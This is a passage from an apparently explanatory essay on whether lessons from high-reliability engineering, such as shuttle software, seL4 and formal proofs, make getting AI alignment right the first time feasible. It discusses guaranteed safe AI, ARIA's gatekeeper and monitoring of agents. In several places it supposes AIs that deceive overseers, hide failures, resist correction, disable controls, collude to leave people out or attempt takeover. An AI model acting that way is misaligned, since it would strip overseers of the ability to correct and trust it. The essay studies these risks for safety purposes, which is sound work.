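uses in a row without a failure. (The testers used a method that tolerates a few minor failures.) Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that they could never be sure the core had no defects, since that would require testing every possible input. The five defects found later do not contradict the testers' result, because ordinary use may hardly ever trigger them.

That calculation does not depend on the program's length, so a program of a million lines needs no more tests than one of a thousand. The cost of a proof does depend on the program's size, as well as on its structure and the strength of the theorem. Proof may therefore be the only affordable evidence for a small program with a very demanding target, while testing is likely to be much cheaper for a large program with a modest target.

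No accounts separate the two costs cleanly, but the shuttle's records give some idea of the split. Of 164 fairly serious issues that the outside checkers raised, 84 led to no change in the software. Some of these exposed unclear documents, and others led the developers to explain or repeat a test. Work on these 84 issues removed no defects from the code, but it gave NASA better grounds for trusting it.

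Attempting a proof exposes defects, and completing it provides evidence that they are gone. How many defects it finds depends on the project. On LOCK, a secure computer system whose developers kept records from 1987 to 1992, formal methods added about 58 per cent to the cost of the security-critical software and found 68 per cent of the flaws detected in its critical security mechanisms. On another programme, SMG, only 14 per cent of the flaws were of a kind that formal methods could have found.

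The repair of xv6's file-record bug took only a few lines of code, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not trust it at first because it worked in a way that no other part of the file system did. They added it to the official version of xv6 only after proving the whole kernel correct with the repair in place.

Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) reported 0.04 defects per KLOC on another high-security system, which it sold with a one-year warranty. Under a warranty, the supplier promises to repair defects instead of showing that there are none. That is enough for a customer who can survive a failure and wait for the repair.

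## Whether the record makes first-time alignment look feasible or hopeless

Nobody could fix an AI failure that no one survived. Some people who fear such a failure see the record of careful engineering as a warning, because projects much easier than alignment have still gone wrong. Others take it as evidence that people can get hard things right the first time if they prepare well enough. A compromise is to leave the AI itself unverified and rely for assurance on a small, checkable system around it.

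### The argument from irreversible failure

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability, the source of the Viking 1 example, argues roughly as follows:

1. If an AI far more capable than people turned against them, they could not stop it and try again.
2. Developers can therefore experiment only on AIs too weak to do this, in conditions that differ from those that matter.
3. Engineers have lost projects to much smaller differences between testing and use, even when they understood the science.
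4. AI developers understand their models far less well than those engineers understood their machines.
5. An attempt to build such an AI with anything like current methods will therefore fail.

One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over 11 months without gravity, which no vacuum chamber on Earth could have reproduced, and exploded when the engine restarted.

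An AI being tested may also know what is at stake. Yudkowsky compares testing such an AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion. A thief who can tell which sum is worth stealing will return the ten dollars.

Yudkowsky chose these examples because they failed, so they cannot show how often such projects fail. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update. The shuttle reached orbit and returned on its first flight, although NASA later put the chance of losing it on that flight at 1 in 12. Yudkowsky accepts that careful engineers sometimes succeed, and thinks this is largely because they attempt only what should work according to established science. An aerospace engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops people ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks a safe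 superintelligence is even further out of reach.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how little AI developers understand about their systems. The shuttle's first flight was irreversible for the two people aboard, and it succeeded because engineers knew what the software had to do and could simulate most of what might happen to it. The teams behind Line 14 and seL4 understood their systems similarly well. None of these successes shows that people can build reliable systems without such knowledge.

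### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI draws a much more hopeful lesson from engineering. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes two of his Twitter posts. In 2021 he wrote that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough, and that people worried about extinction were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting them. In 2022 he wanted the field to "write a damn specification, even if it's like pulling teeth", which he pictured as hundreds of pages on how an AI should behave in various applications and how much error is acceptable.

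The shuttle example supports Achiam's view that detailed specifications help, but it also suggests that hundreds of pages would be short for one. The specification for the shuttle's GPS upgrade alone ran to 2,500 pages. AI companies already write long documents of this kind. One person who replied to Byrnes described them as a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT, and said they grow as the models become more capable.

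Byrnes is concerned with a later kind of AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it could do things its owners could not have described in advance. It would also make decisions too quickly and in too many places for people to check.

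Byrnes argues that specifying only what an AI must not do, such as break the law, leaves unsolved the problem of how to build an AI that reliably obeys. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If an AI obeys their spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

The engineering cases support Achiam more than this reply suggests, because the systems' builders often left most of the task unspecified. Line 14's proofs cover safety but not punctuality, and seL4's security proofs limit what a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Another person who replied to Byrnes recommended Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers focus on the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible. For instance, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers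 treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent.

Those engineers could describe dangerous outcomes in terms of things their equipment measured or controlled, such as an occupied block of track or a region of memory. An AI running a company would act through contracts, software, persuasion and perhaps new inventions, and the same action could be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. A specification is therefore a realistic basis for assuring an AI with a narrow job, but nobody has shown how to write an adequate one for an AI with an open-ended job.

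Byrnes calls the practices of high-reliability engineering the "bare minimum" for making first-time alignment very difficult instead of hopeless. The first AIs with a chance to seize power irreversibly must already be making decisions that people are happy with, just as the sensor on the Parker Solar Probe had to work the first time it entered the corona. Byrnes guesses that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one.

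He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, the culture and the time for such engineering, and generally the desire. The work is slow. The shuttle team changed less than one line of code per person per working day. Someone with long experience of large cloud systems told Byrnes that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last in money, features and development speed.

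Byrnes offers little evidence about particular companies, and the record suggests that culture depends partly on what customers and regulators demand. Airliner suppliers do the work that DO-178C calls for because regulators expect it. Most metro suppliers did not adopt the B method when the railway standard let them rely on testing. AI companies might likewise do much more assurance work if they could not release a model without it, although they would still lack the necessary theory.

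### Learning from failures that people survive

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, responded to *AGI Ruin* by accusing Yudkowsky of blurring the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects developers to learn a lot by trial and error.

Sam Marks added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith similarly argued that developers could learn from failures that fall short of extinction. They might even catch an AI attempting to take over.

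Yudkowsky denies ever saying that early experiments teach nothing. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He asks whether they will learn enough. NASA had learned from earlier probes, and without that knowledge the Mars Observer would have failed sooner. France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along most of its borders. In 1940 German troops came through a gap at the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible, and France had no chance to apply the lesson.

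So the two sides disagree about an amount, namely how much of what developers learn from weaker AIs will still be true of stronger ones. The shuttle provides a rare number for something similar. Before its first flight, people found about 55 errors that could have killed a crew, and four more flew. Of the fatal errors now known, the share they caught in time was

55 / (55 + 4) ≈ 93 per cent.

That was enough, because none of the emergencies that would have triggered the other four happened on that flight.

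The same 93 per cent would be less reassuring for an AI. The shuttle's remaining errors could do harm only if an engine happened to fail at the wrong moment, whereas an AI with bad aims might look for its opportunity. Some flaws may also be absent from weaker AIs. Suppose a training method has 100 serious flaws and 90 of them appear in weaker models. Perfect experiments on those models would leave ten. If each has a 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one is

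0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent.

More experiments on weak models would not improve the chance of success, but a theory that predicted the hidden flaws might. If weaker models lacked only one of the 100 flaws, the chance would be 95 per cent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real share of hidden flaws, so anyone confident that iteration will work or fail is implicitly guessing it.

Experience can also mislead, as Ariane 4's safe flights did. A warning helps only if people act on it in time, which the US Army failed to do at Dhahran. If developers caught an AI attempting to take over, the benefit would depend on how they responded.

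### Many attempts at the blueprint

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at a method of alignment. Engineers with good enough blueprints do not have to build a bridge 100 times to know that it will stand. The essay assumes that some level of understanding would satisfy even the pessimists, and that researchers could reach it without building the dangerous AI. They could then make many attempts at the blueprint before their single attempt at the AI. The main risk it identifies is that someone will build the AI before the blueprint is ready.

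Bridges offer only limited reassurance about getting alignment right first time, because engineers had many full-size failures to learn from while they developed the theory that now lets them trust a blueprint for a new bridge. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

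The essay's other example is better. Before the first nuclear test, researchers established that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, with no chance to learn from a failure. They could do this because their theory covered the untested case. Byrnes says AI researchers lack such a theory.

The essay also argues that limits on a weak AI often carry over to a stronger version. AlphaGo, for example, became better at Go than any human player without starting to play chess. But AlphaGo could only output Go moves, so its designers did not have to rely on its motives. An AI that runs a company would need far more freedom to act.

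*Learning to get things right first time*, an older proposal, suggests training people in this general skill. Programmers would write or edit code that had to be bug-free, without being able to test it, in paid courses or competitions with cash prizes. The hope was that the habits they learned would help with other problems that allow only one attempt, such as giving an AI good values. It mentions the shuttle's code as a model.

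The shuttle team found most of its errors before formal testing began, which shows how much careful reading can achieve. But simulators and crew training exposed serious errors that the team's inspectors had missed. As an exercise, writing code without testing it might make programmers more careful, but it would be a poor way to build the final system.

One reader of the proposal objected that people cannot write faultless requirements for anything complicated, however well they write code. Another recommended simulation as the way to turn a single attempt into many, and gave missile defence as an example. But simulation would have revealed the Patriot's fault only if someone had thought to run it for 100 hours. The proposal's author agreed that simulation would be an important tool, and suggested that even a method that halved the number of bugs but worked at a twentieth of the normal speed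 would be worth knowing.

### Checking the AI's actions instead of its mind

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which would not require proving that an AI has good motives. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and others can check the result.

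Suppose an AI drives a cart around a warehouse:

- The world model says that the cart moves at most 2 metres in any second and stays where it is when told to stop.
- The specification says that the cart must never touch a wall.
- The verifier approves the AI's command for the next second only if every wall is more than 2 metres away. Otherwise it stops the cart.

If the cart starts clear of the walls, it will never touch one. This holds however complicated the AI is and whatever its goals are, because the proof does not refer to the AI. But the proof depends on the world model. If the floor is wet and the cart can slide an extra metre, it can hit the wall even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include every relevant effect and to err on the side of caution, for example by assuming that the cart might move 4 metres.

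They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

As in the engineering successes, a small, verified part limits a large, unverified one. The approach is more ambitious because the specification might have to include a rule that the AI must never harm a person. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over possible ones.

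*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal methods for agents built on language models. Monitoring an agent while it runs was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. One step is enough for the cart, because standing still is always safe. But an agent that handles a company's payments might do harm through a series of transactions that each look acceptable.

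The review also found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the syntax is usually correct but the meaning is often wrong. A proof based on such a translation gives false confidence, as the proofs of the faulty FrodoKEM code did. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely.

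### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build something like this. Its Safeguarded AI programme, first led by David Dalrymple, would use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AIs within agreed limits for a particular application (ARIA, 2024). The original plan listed balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and improving clinical trials as possible demonstrations. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

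The programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the project, because AI had advanced faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought it likely that none of the applicants would have been selected anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

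ARIA later dropped its next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally dangerous AI without one.

In 2026 Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann (ARIA, 2026). In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The £59 million programme, due to end in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. It is developing open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and will first apply them to software that attackers might target. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power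 grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

ARIA changed course before trying a gatekeeper on a real power grid, so this history does not show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But the plan depended on AI progress being slow enough and on wide agreement to use the result. The shuttle and Line 14 projects were in an easier position, because one organisation could decide that nothing would run until the checks were complete.

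The new plan benefits from the drop in proof costs that the xv6 project demonstrated. But as agents produce more proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and check. That takes work even in a single industry. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains as part of modelling those chains. Ammann also lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, because the agents' usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. So even a programme that avoids blind trust in AI needs partly aligned AI.

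### The world has no specification

In a LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defends proof by arguing that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they do not have to verify every possible system. He also argues that physicists have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models built on those laws.

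One participant accepts that a program could carry a proof that it never drives two motors in opposite directions. But the participant asks how anyone would specify that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the verifier would need the code of every system the program might contact. The participant thinks it would be much harder still to prove that a piece of synthetic DNA cannot indirectly harm people.

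The engineering record supports this objection. Line 14's proofs don't rule out a surveyor having measured a slope wrongly, and seL4's proofs assume that the hardware matches its model. Bloomfield and Rushby write that identifying assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system. They also claim that nobody recognised any of the social hazards of recent computer systems until the harm had been done. That claim is too sweeping to prove, but a safety specification for a very capable AI would have to identify such hazards before they caused harm.

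Omohundro's own aim is narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, and to use provably secure hardware to limit the computing power an AI can obtain and its ability to copy itself. These goals are much easier to specify. For example, engineers can prove that a device never reveals its encryption key. The attackers' failure to escape from a virtual machine on Boeing's seL4 helicopter suggests that such protection can be worth having. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that formal verification could secure a large share of the vulnerable components but cannot eliminate every risk.

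Another participant objects that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. Verified infrastructure would limit what a misaligned AI could do and might give people more time, but it would not make the AI aligned.

### Whether alignment needs near-zero defects

The shuttle's software had hundreds of errors, but none of them killed a crew, partly because people could usually take over in orbit. If people could correct an AI in the same way, it might be safe despite having many flaws.

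For this to work, someone has to notice the failure, have time to respond, and still have a way to intervene. The Cambrian line's signallers did not notice their failure, a shuttle crew would have had only seconds to respond to the booster fault, and Viking 1's controllers had no way to send a repair. A misaligned AI might also hide its failures or resist correction, which no error in the shuttle's software could do.

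Relying on correction also transfers the demand for reliability to whatever does the correcting. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 mistakes a year that would be irreversible if left alone, and people fail to correct one in 10,000. The expected number of irreversible failures is

1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years. To reduce this to one in a thousand years without improving the AI, people could miss only one mistake in a million. Nobody could assume that rate from ordinary supervision, especially if the AI's worst mistakes were also the hardest to recognise.

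Still, most flaws do not need to be this rare. If an AI invents a court case or signs a bad contract, people can usually find out and repair the damage. But developers must avoid flaws that would lead an AI to deceive its overseers, disable their controls or do something else that nobody could reverse. Alignment may therefore need near-zero defects in only a few respects, which is a much smaller task than making an AI that never errs.

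The designers of seL4 reduced their task in a similar way, by putting the protection into a small kernel. AI developers can do this with external controls, but not yet with an AI's motives. A model's willingness to accept correction is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions changed too. So the list of essential properties may be short, but nobody can separate them from the rest of the model and prove that they hold.

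Someone with a background in reliable computing suggested to Byrnes that numbers might help. Developers will run whole data centres of AIs, and if 99.9 per cent of them are aligned, the problem becomes one of building a reliable institution from unreliable members. Suppose three AIs must approve every important action, and each wrongly approves a harmful one once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, all three will approve it once in a billion times. But if just 1 per cent of each AI's wrong approvals come from a flaw that all three share, they will all approve it at least

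0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 times,

or 10,000 times as often. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they would probably share far more than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that several superintelligent AIs could negotiate an arrangement that suited all of them and left people out.

Developers would also face more critical tries after the first, as they built more capable AIs. If each of 100 generations carried a 1 per cent risk of irreversible failure, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved each time, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent. An aligned AI might make the risk fall that quickly by helping to align its successor. The shuttle's risk fell more slowly, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90 over 30 years, and NASA learned some of what it needed from two fatal accidents.
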